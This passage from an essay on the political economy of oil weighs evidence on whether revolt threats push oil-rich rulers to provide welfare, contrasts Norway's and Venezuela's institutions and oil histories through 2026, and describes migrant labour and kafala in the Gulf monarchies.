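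The main method is a generalised synthetic control. Suppose a country's secondary enrolment was rising before a threat, partly because schooling was spreading everywhere. The method estimates these common trends from countries that faced no such threat. It then uses the years before the threat to estimate how closely the threatened country followed each trend, and projects what its enrolment would have been without the threat. If the projection is 35 per cent and actual enrolment is 50 per cent, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

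The table gives average effects over the 15 years after a threat began. Health and education equality are rated from 0 to 4. At 0, at least three-quarters of citizens lack access to decent basic health care, or at least three-quarters of children lack access to decent basic schooling, and at 4 fewer than one in twenty do. Effects on enrolment are in percentage points. The number of threatened countries is in brackets, and "ns" marks effects not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

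| Outcome | Centre-seeking, oil-rich | Centre-seeking, oil-poor | Separatist, oil-rich | Separatist, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health equality | +0.25 (14) | −0.01 ns (16) | +0.06 ns (5) | +0.05 ns (7) |
| Education equality | +0.22 (16) | −0.09 ns (16) | +0.36 (5) | −0.12 (7) |
| Primary enrolment | +9.7 (7) | −5.9 (8) | −8.9 (3) | +11.5 (4) |
| Secondary enrolment | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 ns (13) | +0.4 ns (4) | −5.5 (6) |

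Only oil-rich countries with centre-seeking movements improved on all four measures. Their secondary enrolment rose by 15 points, which is a large gain. Secondary schools are a better test than primary schools because governments have to commit more money to them and foreign donors have helped less. The gains in equality were much smaller, about a quarter of a step on a four-step scale.

Some of the other results fit Eibl and Hertog's argument less well. Education equality improved more in oil-rich states with separatist movements than in those with centre-seeking ones. Primary enrolment rose by 11.5 points in oil-poor countries with separatists, the group where they expected the worst results. These estimates come from five and four countries respectively, so a few countries can change the averages considerably. The primary enrolment models also performed worst in checks of the years before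 the threat.

Even the main result rests on only 7 to 16 threatened oil states, depending on the outcome. Eibl and Hertog therefore also ran a difference-in-differences model, which compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere and lets the effect vary with oil income. Its coefficients imply that a centre-seeking threat raises secondary enrolment by about 8 points in a country with $8,000 of oil rents per head, roughly half the average effect of 15 points in the table. The direction is the same, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the average effect.

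The effect also appeared only for leftist movements. Eibl and Hertog had few religious or fascist movements to study and hesitate to draw a firm conclusion. But leftists usually demand a fairer distribution of wealth, which a government can partly meet with schools and clinics, while these may not satisfy a movement that wants religious law. If so, oil rulers were responding to a demand that public services could partly meet, and not just to the danger of losing power. Marxist movements like the one in Dhofar are much rarer now than in 1970.

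Threats do not arise at random. Poor services may provoke a revolt, and oil may encourage one by giving people more to demand. A country that has just struck oil could therefore face a rebellion and build new schools without the rebellion being the reason. Eibl and Hertog allow for differences in oil income, and they found no effect when they pretended that each threat had begun two years earlier. They also point out that a country whose services were getting worse would have to reverse that decline before showing any gain. These are reasonable defences, but they can't rule out every other cause.

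*Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) finds that low levels of oil and gas revenue make nonviolent resistance more likely to begin, while high levels make it less likely. Oil-rich countries that do face a mass movement may therefore be unusual in other ways. Some rulers may also have spent generously because they feared the public, before anyone organised against them. Eibl and Hertog's test would count their countries as unthreatened and so understate the effect of threats.

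Another problem is that the test follows countries rather than rulers. If a leftist movement took power and built schools itself, enrolment would rise after the threat even if the old regime had conceded nothing. The main model includes a measure of leftist ideology, which should help, but case studies like the one on Oman are better evidence of who built the schools and why.

Physical repression rose after threats of both kinds, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries. Oil-rich rulers seem to have used welfare and repression together, like the ruler with a rent of 400 in the illustration. Better schooling after a revolt therefore doesn't mean the government became gentler towards its opponents. Eibl and Hertog also found no systematic increase in the state's administrative capacity. Such a government may run schools and clinics well but be poor at regulating businesses or collecting information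 about its people.

They also left half of their theory untested, because their design can't show whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil. The claim that these unthreatened rulers become kleptocrats by default still rests on the models and on cases such as Equatorial Guinea.

### Protests without a revolutionary movement

Rulers may also respond to unrest that falls short of an organised attempt to overthrow them. *Oil, Dissent, and Distribution* (Mazaheri 2017) finds that oil-rich countries with demonstrations or riots provided better water and sanitation than those without. Among countries with mass movements, services were better where the movements were nonviolent rather than violent.

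This seems hard to reconcile with Oman, where rebels were fighting a war. Timing may explain the difference. Mazaheri studied yearly changes since 1990, and fighting can close schools and damage water pipes in the short run. Eibl and Hertog looked at the following fifteen years and found that most of the improvements took a few years to appear. A violent movement might therefore disrupt services at first but frighten the government into improving them later.

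In 2011, after uprisings had overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, most Gulf rulers spent heavily to prevent the same from happening to them. *When power grows out of the oil barrel* (Guthrie, 2019) contrasts other Arab governments, which used soldiers against protesters, with most Gulf governments, which handed out cash and energy subsidies. Saudi Arabia announced packages worth about $130 billion. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600, officially to mark national anniversaries. In Oman, where people did protest, Qaboos promised 50,000 jobs.

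Most of these rulers faced nothing like the movements of the 1960s. They seem to have been reacting to what had happened to other rulers, so fear of a movement can be enough to produce concessions. The packages are weaker evidence about lasting welfare, because a one-off payment is much easier to stop than a school system. Bahrain was again the exception, as its government crushed a large protest movement with the help of troops from its neighbours.

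*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. But only some transfers are self-enforcing, meaning that the government still has an interest in paying once the danger has passed.

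### Whether the concessions last

Drago and Laine discuss Eibl and Hertog's findings in The Intelligence Curse and doubt that revolts offer people a lasting solution. The ruler still has no financial reason to invest in the people, so he could buy them off while they are dangerous and return to repression later. Drago and Laine also expect AI to make revolts easier to detect and defeat, which would change the numbers in the illustration.

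Leftist movements had virtually disappeared in Oman by the late 1970s, but the government has continued to provide generous public services. This is evidence against the idea that rulers take concessions back as soon as they can. Eibl and Hertog cite research on other countries where welfare programmes were hard to reverse, partly because cuts give scattered opponents a common cause.

Rulers elsewhere in the Gulf also seem wary of taking money back from citizens. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, taxes remain highly sensitive in the Gulf, and Kuwait and Qatar had yet to introduce a value-added tax meant to cover the whole region. Governments that did introduce new taxes presented them as a way of passing wealth from foreigners back to citizens.

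Qaboos's successor, Haitham, had good reason to economise when he took over in 2020, with high youth unemployment and a budget deficit of 8 per cent, according to the Wilson Center's *Oman*. He is reducing the old generosity, but slowly and with concessions. His government introduced a value-added tax in 2021, but when people protested over unemployment a few weeks later, he promised tens of thousands of jobs. In 2025 he approved the country's first personal income tax, which applies only to high incomes and is due to start in 2028.

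The two sides disagree about how likely the ruler is to be overthrown if he ends welfare, and the illustration shows why this matters. Suppose the revolt is over and he still spends 20 on welfare, which leaves him with an expected income of 76. If ending welfare would leave him with a 10 per cent chance of overthrow, his expected income would rise to 90, so he would end it. If the cuts would bring people back onto the streets and raise the chance to 30 per cent, his expected income would fall to 70, so he would keep the programme. At 24 per cent, he would be indifferent between the two. A welfare programme can therefore outlast the movement that prompted it for as long as cutting it might provoke another.

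Governments sometimes risk cutting subsidies. In November 2019 Iran raised the price of subsidised petrol by at least half overnight. *Oil and Contention* argues that people in oil-producing areas had additional reasons to protest, such as pollution, unequal access to oil jobs and the feeling that they saw none of the revenue. The cut united people against the government, as the research on welfare programmes would predict, but security forces killed hundreds of protesters and the higher price remained.

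I think Drago and Laine are right that this kind of generosity depends on fear, but they underestimate how long it can last. The Dhofar rebels lost their war about fifty years ago, and Omanis still have the schools and clinics they gained as concessions, although no sultan in that time could be sure that his people no longer posed a threat.

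## Institutions and the cases of Norway and Venezuela

Fear of revolt may explain Oman's clinics but explains little about Norway, which introduced national insurance for its whole population in 1967, two years before discovering its first large oil field. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the democracy and bureaucracy it already had. On this view, whether oil does a country good or harm depends on the courts, parliament and civil service it has when it finds the oil. Venezuela, where large-scale oil production began under a dictator in the 1920s, is the usual contrast.

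### Producing or grabbing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, describe entrepreneurs who can either run a business or spend their time getting hold of resource rents, which they call grabbing. Producers also get some of the rent, and the country's institutions determine how much. The quality of institutions, *λ*, is a producer's share of the rent divided by a grabber's share. Grabbers take all the rent when *λ* is 0, and both get equal shares when it is 1, so nobody then gains by giving up production.

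Everyone produces as long as

*λ* ≥ *R* / (*R* + *N* × *π*),

where *R* is the total rent, *N* is the number of entrepreneurs and *π* is the profit each makes from production when all of them produce.

Suppose there are 100 entrepreneurs and each makes $1 million from production. The table shows what one of them would earn by staying in business or by becoming the country's first grabber. The numbers are invented.

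| Total rent, US$ million | *λ* | Income from producing, US$ million | Income from grabbing, US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A country with a *λ* of 0.25 can cope with $25 million of rent but not with $50 million, so more oil can harm an economy even if its courts get no worse.

In the model, once grabbing is under way, additional rent makes the whole country poorer. The oil adds to national income, but it also draws entrepreneurs out of production. Each one who leaves reduces demand for the remaining businesses, which makes them less profitable and leads more entrepreneurs to leave. The resulting loss is larger than the gain from the oil.

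Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resource wealth as exports of oil, metals, crops and other primary products relative to national income in 1970. Their index of institutions runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. In their main estimate, the effect of resources on yearly growth is

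−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

Norway's score of 0.96 gives an effect of +0.44, and Venezuela's score of 0.56 gives −5.72. Extra resource exports worth 10 per cent of national income would make almost no difference to Norway's growth but would lower Venezuela's by 0.57 percentage points a year. Over 25 years, that would leave Venezuela about 13 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been.

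The resource curse disappears at a score of about 0.93. According to Mehlum and colleagues, 15 of the 87 countries reach that level, and all are rich. The index may therefore partly measure something else that rich countries have in common. Botswana, which Mehlum and colleagues present as a success of good institutions, scores only 0.70. Its diamonds also have little effect on the test's result, because its resource exports were only 5 per cent of national income in 1970.

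Norway's figure for resource exports is also from 1970, a year before the country produced any oil, so the test can't show how Norwegian institutions dealt with oil wealth. When Mehlum and colleagues divide 42 resource-rich countries into two equal groups by institutional quality, Venezuela is in the better group, even though its income per head was shrinking by 0.84 per cent a year. Indonesia scores 0.37 for institutional quality and grew by 4.74 per cent a year.

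The result is also weaker without the African countries, and is then no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. And growth could improve institutions rather than the other way round. Mehlum and colleagues cite a study that addressed this by predicting institutional quality from latitude and the use of European languages, which growth since 1965 can't have changed much. That study still found that the effect of resources on growth depended on institutions.

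### Public jobs as payment for support

*Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) focuses more on politicians than on entrepreneurs. In its model, an incumbent decides how much oil to sell before an election and how much to leave in the ground. He can keep the revenue or use it to give his supporters public jobs. Jobs work better than promises of cash because he would have no reason to pay the cash after winning, whereas firing people he has already hired is costly.

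A politician who might lose power cares too little about the oil he leaves behind. For example, suppose he could sell some oil for $100 million now or $150 million after the election. If he has a 50 per cent chance of winning, waiting is worth only $75 million to him, so he sells now and the country loses $50 million. If hiring supporters raises his chance to 80 per cent, waiting is worth $120 million to him, so he leaves the oil in the ground.

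A lasting oil boom makes office more valuable, which gives the politician who holds it a reason to hand out public jobs in return for support. The boom can improve the management of the oil while damaging the rest of the economy, because people leave productive private jobs for public ones that produce little. Whether the country ends up poorer depends on whether politicians can hand out jobs as they please. If officials have to hire on merit, the jobs win no support and the boom raises income.

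Robinson and colleagues extend the model to dictators, who need the support of a smaller group, and get the same results. But someone would have to make the dictator hire on merit, and the model doesn't include anyone who could.

Robinson and colleagues cite Venezuela's expansion of public employment during the oil boom as evidence. Venezuela also exported 21 per cent less oil in 1974–75, when prices were high, than in the two previous years. That would fit a government with more reason to save oil for later, although they acknowledge that OPEC was restricting output to raise prices. In a later note, *Political foundations of the resource curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2014) admitted an error in one of the model's equations and showed that a simpler version gave the same results.

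The first model implies reforms that secure property and contracts, and the second implies limits on patronage. The article *The resource curse* tests the two against each other with data from many countries and finds more support for the first, which concerns the institutions that govern the private sector. However, it uses Polity's democracy ratings, which measure only very indirectly whether ministers give jobs to their friends.

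### Whether oil makes the institutions

Both models take institutions as given, but the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) that oil can create them. Countries such as Venezuela built their modern states while already relying on oil revenue. Their governments learned to negotiate with foreign companies and to spend, but never had to learn to tax their populations. Businesses, unions and officials came to depend on the spending and resisted cuts. These governments promised even more when oil prices rose and borrowed when prices fell.

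Karl's account and the models agree about Norway, because it had a working state before it had oil, but they disagree about Venezuela. If oil weakened Venezuela's institutions, and those weak institutions then ruined its oil economy, the institutions are only half of the explanation. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) accept this possibility in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, where they write that badly governed countries suffer a "double resource curse" if resources also damage their institutions.

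Oil could also strengthen democratic institutions. Dunning, in *Crude Democracy* (2008), argues that this is most likely in countries where private wealth is very unequal and oil does not dominate the economy. Like Morrison, he expects oil revenue to make democracy cheaper for the rich, because an elected government can then tax them less. But oil revenue also makes control of the government more valuable, which gives the rich another reason to seize it.

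Inequality can determine whether oil makes a coup more or less attractive to the rich. Suppose the rich have a private income of 100. In a very unequal country, the majority would take 40 of it in tax without oil but only 10 with oil. A coup would end the tax and, if there is oil, give the rich 15 in oil revenue. Oil therefore reduces their gain from a coup from 40 to 25. In a more equal country, the majority might take 10 without oil and nothing with it, so oil raises the gain from 10 to 15. If a coup brought 40 in oil revenue instead of 15, oil would make it more attractive in both countries.

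The argument implies that democracies that rely on oil in this way should see more conflict over redistribution when rents fall, as *“Crude Democracy” Book Review* (2017) summarises it. Venezuela is one of Dunning's main cases.

### Norway before and after 1969

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, made governments answerable to parliament in 1884 and gave all adults the vote by 1913. Taxes were already about 30 per cent of GDP in the mid-1960s. Norway also had experience with foreign companies that wanted its natural resources. In the early twentieth century, parliament passed laws requiring private owners of large waterfalls to hand them over to the state without compensation when their licences expired, usually after several decades.

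Norway had very little expertise in oil. One of its first experts was Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who had moved there because his son needed medical treatment. Phillips Petroleum, an American company, found the Ekofisk field in late 1969 and began producing from it in 1971. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate directorate to supervise the industry, so the company did not regulate itself.

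After oil prices soared in 1973–74, Norway introduced a special tax on petroleum profits. Companies today pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22 per cent plus a special tax of 71.8 per cent. Since they can deduct the ordinary tax before calculating the special one, the combined rate is

22 + 71.8 × (1 − 0.22) = 78 per cent.

Oil companies in Norway can deduct investments from the special tax base immediately, so the state bears most of the cost of a new field and takes most of the profit. A government board sets a standard price for crude oil, the norm price, which companies must use in their tax returns. A company therefore can't reduce its tax by selling oil cheaply to its own subsidiary. The state also owns direct shares in many fields and two-thirds of Equinor, formerly Statoil.

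Norway's parliament set up the sovereign wealth fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's net income from petroleum goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. At the end of 2025 it was worth a little over 21 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion. That is nearly 3.8 million kroner for each of the country's 5.6 million inhabitants.

Since 2001 a rule has allowed the government to spend, over time, only the fund's expected real return, which parliament put at 4 per cent a year at first and at 3 per cent since 2017. The government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. In its budget proposal for 2026, the finance ministry planned to use about 579 billion kroner, or 2.8 per cent of the fund.

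In terms of the two models, the fund makes oil revenue harder to grab and to use for patronage. A minister can't order it to rescue a shipyard in his constituency, and whatever the government takes out goes through the same budget votes as tax revenue. The spending rule is still a political agreement that a majority in parliament could abandon next year, so Robinson and colleagues go too far when they describe Norway's oil rents as completely depoliticised. The rule has lasted because the large parties have kept supporting it.

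### A state that still lives on its workers

Norway is a weak example of what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because most Norwegians work and pay substantial tax. About 2.9 million people, roughly seven in ten of those aged 15 to 74, have a job. The petroleum industry and its suppliers account for around 200,000 of those jobs, or 7 per cent.

Norway's total tax revenue has been around 40 per cent of GDP in recent years. That includes taxes on oil companies, but taxes on personal income, payrolls and consumption come to more than a quarter of GDP. Drago and Laine's figure of 30 per cent for oil's share of state revenue also makes the state look more dependent on oil than it is, because most of that money goes into the fund before the government spends any of it. Withdrawals from the fund cover about a quarter of government spending.

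If Norwegians stopped working and paying taxes, Norway's oil fund would have to be about four times as large to pay for the same government at the same rate of withdrawal. Even then, Norway would need people to teach children and care for the old. The government therefore has the same financial reasons as Sweden's or Denmark's to keep people healthy and educated, and oil revenue makes doing so easier to afford.

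The spending rule helps to preserve these reasons. The government could have cut other taxes a great deal if it had spent its petroleum income as it arrived. Because it saved the income instead, it still depends on taxpayers. This effect may not last, though. Withdrawals of three per cent grow as the fund grows, and they now equal roughly 13 per cent of the economy outside oil and shipping, far more than when the rule began. A government that gets a quarter of its budget from foreign shares and bonds is slightly closer to a rentier state than one that gets a twentieth.

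### Venezuela's democracy and the end of the boom

Juan Vicente Gómez ruled Venezuela from 1908 to 1935, and foreign companies began producing oil there on a large scale in the 1920s. By the end of that decade Venezuela was the world's largest oil exporter and had not yet held a free national election with universal suffrage. Its first period of mass democracy, from 1945 to 1948, ended in a coup.

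After another dictator fell in January 1958, leaders of the three main non-communist parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo. They excluded the communists and promised to accept the result of the coming election, share government posts and follow a common programme. Oil revenue made the agreement much easier to keep, since governments could pay for schools, higher wages and business subsidies while also keeping the army content. Dunning cites a well-known older literature that credits oil with the stability of Venezuelan democracy, in line with his own theory.

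Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and created PDVSA to run it. High oil prices in the 1970s led governments to expand public employment and start huge industrial projects, and they also borrowed abroad. When prices fell in the 1980s, they had debts to repay and a population used to low taxes. In 1983 the government devalued the currency, and in 1986 the oil price collapsed. Venezuela exported 12 per cent more oil that year, but its export revenue still fell sharply.

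In February 1989 Venezuela's newly elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, raised the price of petrol as part of an austerity programme. Bus fares went up, riots spread from the outskirts of Caracas, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Army officers led by Hugo Chávez attempted a coup in 1992. Conflict increased when rents fell, as Dunning's theory predicts.

Falling rents also led the Venezuelan government to give citizens more say and tax them more, as the tax theory would predict, at least for a while. Venezuelans elected their state governors directly for the first time in 1989, and the government introduced a value-added tax in 1993. But incomes had been falling for years and many voters blamed the parties that had made the pact, and in 1998 they elected Chávez.

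### Chávez and the loss of checks

Chávez had a new constitution in place by the end of 1999, but PDVSA was harder to control. Its managers had considerable independence from politicians and were not accountable to the public either. Chávez accused them of running a state within the state and keeping money from the treasury. The complaint had some basis, since the company had bought refineries abroad and was paying the government a smaller share of its income.

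In 2002 Chávez tried to replace PDVSA's leadership. He survived a coup in April and then a strike that stopped much of the oil industry that winter. Afterwards he dismissed around 18,000 employees, nearly half the company's staff, including many of its engineers. In 2004 his supporters in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats.

Venezuela also had a fund meant to save oil revenue for bad years, but it gave little protection because the government it was meant to restrain could change its rules. The outgoing government set it up in 1998. Chávez's government then changed the rules and had withdrawn most of the money by 2003. Chávez later used a different fund to spend oil revenue outside the ordinary budget.

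Even after the loss of checks, Chávez spent heavily on clinics, subsidised food and adult education as oil prices rose from 2003, and poverty fell substantially. He needed votes, especially before a recall referendum in 2004, and the poor were a large part of his coalition. This spending is a problem for the institutional argument as an explanation of how generous a ruler is. The argument better explains why nobody could stop him from borrowing during a boom or running down the oil company. The same years also fit poorly with Dunning's argument, because rents rose while democracy weakened.

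The courts and the legislature constrained the president even less under Nicolás Maduro, who took office in 2013. The opposition won control of the legislature in 2015. In 2017 the government created a Constituent Assembly that never wrote a constitution but gave itself powers to replace the legislature, as la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) recounts. The authorities barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado from the 2024 presidential election. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, and she accused the government of stealing the election from the candidate who ran in her place, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Delcy Rodríguez promete eleições limpas na Venezuela, mas não anuncia data*.

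### What caused the collapse

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2020, according to IMF estimates. Nearly eight million people have left, out of a pre-crisis population of about 30 million. The causes overlap, but they began at different times, which helps to separate them.

The price of oil fell first. The table uses rounded figures for output, based on OPEC's independent estimates, and for the average price of Venezuelan crude. The last column multiplies the two to give the value of production before costs.

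| Year | Output, million barrels a day | Price per barrel, US$ | Value of a day's output, US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.4 | 100 | 240 |
| 2016 | 2.2 | 35 | 77 |
| 2019 | 0.8 | 55 | 44 |

The fall in the oil price caused almost all of the loss up to 2016. If output had stayed at 2.4 million barrels a day, it would still have been worth only $84 million a day in 2016. After 2016 the price recovered but output collapsed. If output had stayed at its 2016 level, Venezuela would have produced oil worth $121 million a day in 2019, so the fall in output cost it about $28 billion that year.

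Venezuela's economy shrank by three-quarters, more than a fall in the oil price normally causes, and other exporters survived the same fall. Venezuela had borrowed during the boom and had almost no savings left. Its government had nationalised farms and factories, and it controlled prices and access to foreign currency. When dollars ran short, businesses could not buy imported parts or materials. The government printed money to cover its deficit, which led to hyperinflation. PDVSA lacked the money and the engineers to maintain its wells.

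The United States barred the Venezuelan government and PDVSA from new borrowing on American markets in August 2017. In January 2019 it imposed sanctions on PDVSA that cut the company off from its most important customers. Oil output had already fallen to about 1.9 million barrels a day when the borrowing ban took effect, so about a fifth of the decline between 2016 and 2019 came before either measure.

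The economist Francisco Rodríguez argued in 2019 that the financial sanctions had done much of the damage. He pointed out that oil output in Venezuela and Colombia had fallen at similar rates after prices dropped, until August 2017, when Venezuela's began to fall much faster. Dany Bahar and colleagues at Brookings and Harvard replied that Colombia was a poor comparison and that living standards had collapsed before the sanctions. In November 2017 Maduro also put a general with no experience in the oil industry in charge of PDVSA, and the authorities arrested dozens of its managers.

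How much of the decline sanctions explain depends partly on what one measures. Venezuela's economy had lost about a quarter of its output by the end of 2016, before any of these sanctions, and it lost about another half of the original total by the end of 2020. Even if sanctions caused all of the later loss, they would account for no more than two-thirds of the decline. Their true share must be lower, because hyperinflation and the decay of PDVSA would have continued without them, and the pandemic came in 2020. But imports, which better reflect what families could buy, had already fallen by around three-quarters between 2012 and 2016. On that measure, sanctions can explain much less of the damage. They clearly made a recovery harder, but nobody has convincingly worked out by how much.

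### Venezuela in 2026

American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president with Washington's support. The legislature opened the oil industry to foreign investors the same month. Output rose from 924,000 barrels a day in January to 1.224 million in October, according to official figures in Infobae's *La producción petrolera de Venezuela mantiene el crecimiento* (2026). Output in 1998 was 3.1 million barrels a day. OPEC's independent estimate for October 2026 is 1.158 million, and exports fell in November to their lowest level since February, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Oil Exports Fall to 9-Month Low* (2026).

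So far there is little sign that the additional oil has helped ordinary workers. Infobae puts the monthly minimum wage and state pension at 14 US cents at the official exchange rate. The government also pays bonuses worth far more, but a government can stop paying a bonus more easily than it can cut a wage.

In August Rodríguez and Donald Trump announced an agreement to develop a fifth of Venezuela's oil reserves through a company in which the Pentagon has a 35 per cent stake. Rodríguez's government has been negotiating with part of the opposition since then. La Opinión's *Sin acuerdo definitivo, Gobierno y oposición extienden las conversaciones en Venezuela* lists agreements to replace the whole Supreme Court, which still sides with the ruling party, and to review the laws the authorities have used to bar politicians from office. In October the legislature appointed 12 representatives of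 civil society and 11 deputies to a committee that will assess candidates for the court. Global Voices' *Venezuela’s transition journey* (2026) reports that Venezuelan human rights groups support the reform but warn that it could be cosmetic.

According to El Espectador's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no anuncia una fecha*, the American plan is to renew the court and then the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant and open a six-month period for calling an election. As of 3 December, the vote had no date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026).

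Rodríguez says that her knowledge of the state makes her the right person to lead the change. She was president of the Constituent Assembly that took over the legislature's powers in 2017. The main pressure on her to give up power seems to come from Washington, which also has a stake in the oil. Much will depend on what this foreign patron wants, as it did with Britain in Oman. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that Trump suggested in October that Venezuela should become the 51st American state and elect a governor instead of a president.

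### The same price falls in both countries

Norway and Venezuela both export oil, so falls in its price hit them at the same time. In 1986 Norway's government proposed a higher petrol tax, lost a vote of confidence in parliament and resigned. Its successor devalued the currency and cut spending. In 1989 a rise in petrol prices in Venezuela led to riots and mass killings. After the oil price fell again in 2014, Norway's oil industry shed tens of thousands of jobs, and in 2016 the government for the first time took more out of its oil fund than it put in. It could do so because, unlike Venezuela, it had saved during the boom.

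In Norway, parliament, the tax system and the civil service kept working, and no government took control of the fund for its own purposes. In Venezuela, the parties lost their voters first, and then Chávez and Maduro took over the oil company, the courts and finally the legislature. The order matters because Venezuela's democracy had survived for forty years, most of them with oil as the government's main source of income. Whatever oil had done to its institutions, they were strong enough for competitive elections and peaceful changes of government until long after the money began to run short.

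In the data that Mehlum and colleagues use, Venezuela's GDP per economically active person in 1965 was about 35 per cent higher than Norway's, though much of it came from oil. The contrast therefore can't be explained simply by Norway having been richer. Norway did have a more equal and better educated society. Oil was also a much larger part of Venezuela's exports, so the same fall in price did more harm there. Venezuela had half a century less experience of representative government when production began, and the United States imposed sanctions on Venezuela but not on Norway. Any of these differences could have mattered, and a comparison of two countries can't separate their effects.

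Comparing Norway and Venezuela can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of a government's need for taxes and labour. Norway's government faced strong constraints and needed its workers. By the time Venezuela collapsed, its government had few constraints left and had long relied more on oil than on taxpayers. Testing whether strong institutions are enough on their own would require a country with a parliament and courts like Norway's and a government that didn't need its people's work. Neither country has ever met both conditions.

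## Citizens, migrants and rulers' aims in the Gulf monarchies

Kuwait came closer than Norway or Venezuela to combining a working parliament with a government that did not need its citizens' labour. Until 2024 it had an elected assembly that could question ministers and force them out, while oil paid for the state and foreigners did most of the work. Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia also rely on oil, gas and foreign workers, but have no assembly of that kind. All four governments still look after their citizens, so their rulers must have reasons for doing so other than needing their taxes and labour.

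### Economies that need workers but few citizens

Gulf economies need many cooks, nurses, builders and engineers, but few of them have to be citizens. The table gives rounded figures for the mid-2020s. Qatar and the UAE rarely publish statistics by citizenship, so their figures are estimates.

| Country | Non-citizens, % of population | Non-citizens, % of private-sector workers | Employed citizens who work for the state |
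|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | nearly 90 | about 99 | more than four in five |
| UAE | nearly 90 | more than 95 | most |
| Kuwait | about 70 | about 95 | more than four in five |
| Saudi Arabia | about 44 | nearly 80 | roughly half |

In August 2026 a member of the UN committee on racial discrimination said that Kuwait had 3.2 million migrant workers, who made up 85 per cent of its labour force (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait’s Recent Reforms*, 2026). *Visit to Kuwait* (Alsalem, 2026), a UN report on violence against women, gives foreigners' share of employment in 2024 as 78 per cent. The figures may differ because some statistics leave out domestic workers.

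Citizens have little reason to compete for private jobs. Suppose a ministry pays a Kuwaiti 1,500 dinars a month for undemanding work. A shop would have to offer her more than that, but it can hire a foreign cashier for 200.

Employers can pay foreigners so little partly because of kafala, a system that makes a migrant's legal residence depend on a sponsor, usually the employer. The sponsor obtains the worker's visa. If the worker leaves the job without permission, the sponsor can report him for absconding, and he may lose the right to stay in the country. Many workers also arrive in debt to recruitment agents, so they can't afford to go home if the job turns out badly.

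A reform in the UAE gives an idea of how much the restrictions matter. From 2011 the government let many workers change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's consent. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that migrants already in the UAE then earned more and were less likely to leave the country. Firms also hired fewer new migrants and paid them less, probably because they could no longer count on keeping them.

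Other governments have loosened kafala too. In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month. Since 2021 Saudi Arabia has let many private-sector workers change jobs after a year and leave the country without their employer's consent, but the reform excluded domestic workers. Human rights groups have continued to document unpaid wages and confiscated passports in both countries.

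Kuwait has both loosened and tightened employers' control over migrants. Its delegation told the UN committee that the country doesn't impose kafala, and that 27,100 workers had used a 2023 law to change employers. That is less than 1 per cent of Kuwait's migrants. The delegation also said that workers can move without permission if there is a dispute or the employer breaks the contract, which excludes anyone who has simply found a better job. Since July 2025 migrants in the private sector have needed their employer's permission even to leave the country.

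Kuwait registered about 43,000 complaints about late wages between 2022 and 2025 and settled most of them out of court. It recorded only 27 cases of forced labour, which led to three convictions. Workers have good reasons not to report forced labour, so the low count may not mean that it is rare. The interior ministry can deport a migrant in the "public interest" without a judge's approval, and a committee member cited reports of around 40,000 forced deportations in 2025. Migrants can't easily organise either. A new union needs at least 15 Kuwaiti members, according to Alsalem, and the law on unions does not cover domestic workers.

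The pattern in the Gulf is therefore the reverse of the one in Drago and Laine's argument. Migrants produce most of what the private economy sells, yet the state gives them the least and gives the most to citizens, who produce little of that output. The usual incentive to invest in workers is weak here because employers can replace them. When a nurse arrives in Kuwait from India or the Philippines, her family and government have already paid for her schooling, and Kuwait can send her home when she gets old. A government that needs labour has reason to invest in people only if it can't get workers already trained elsewhere.

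### Why Kuwait got a parliament and the UAE got skyscrapers

In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb asks why Kuwait and the UAE, with similar oil wealth per citizen, developed so differently. Kuwait had by far the strongest parliament in the Gulf. The UAE's Federal National Council can only advise, and its rulers appoint half of it. The UAE built a large economy of ports, airlines, hotels and property, while Kuwait still relied mostly on oil. The UAE also let its citizens become a much smaller minority than in Kuwait.

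Herb attributes Kuwait's parliament to the threat from Iraq. In June 1961, days after Kuwait became independent, Iraq claimed it as Iraqi territory. The emir needed his people's support and had to convince other governments that Kuwait was a real country, and the 1962 constitution gave an elected assembly substantial powers. The ruling family suspended the assembly in 1976 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled family again needed Kuwaitis' support and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwait held elections in 1992. No neighbour threatened the UAE's existence in the same way.

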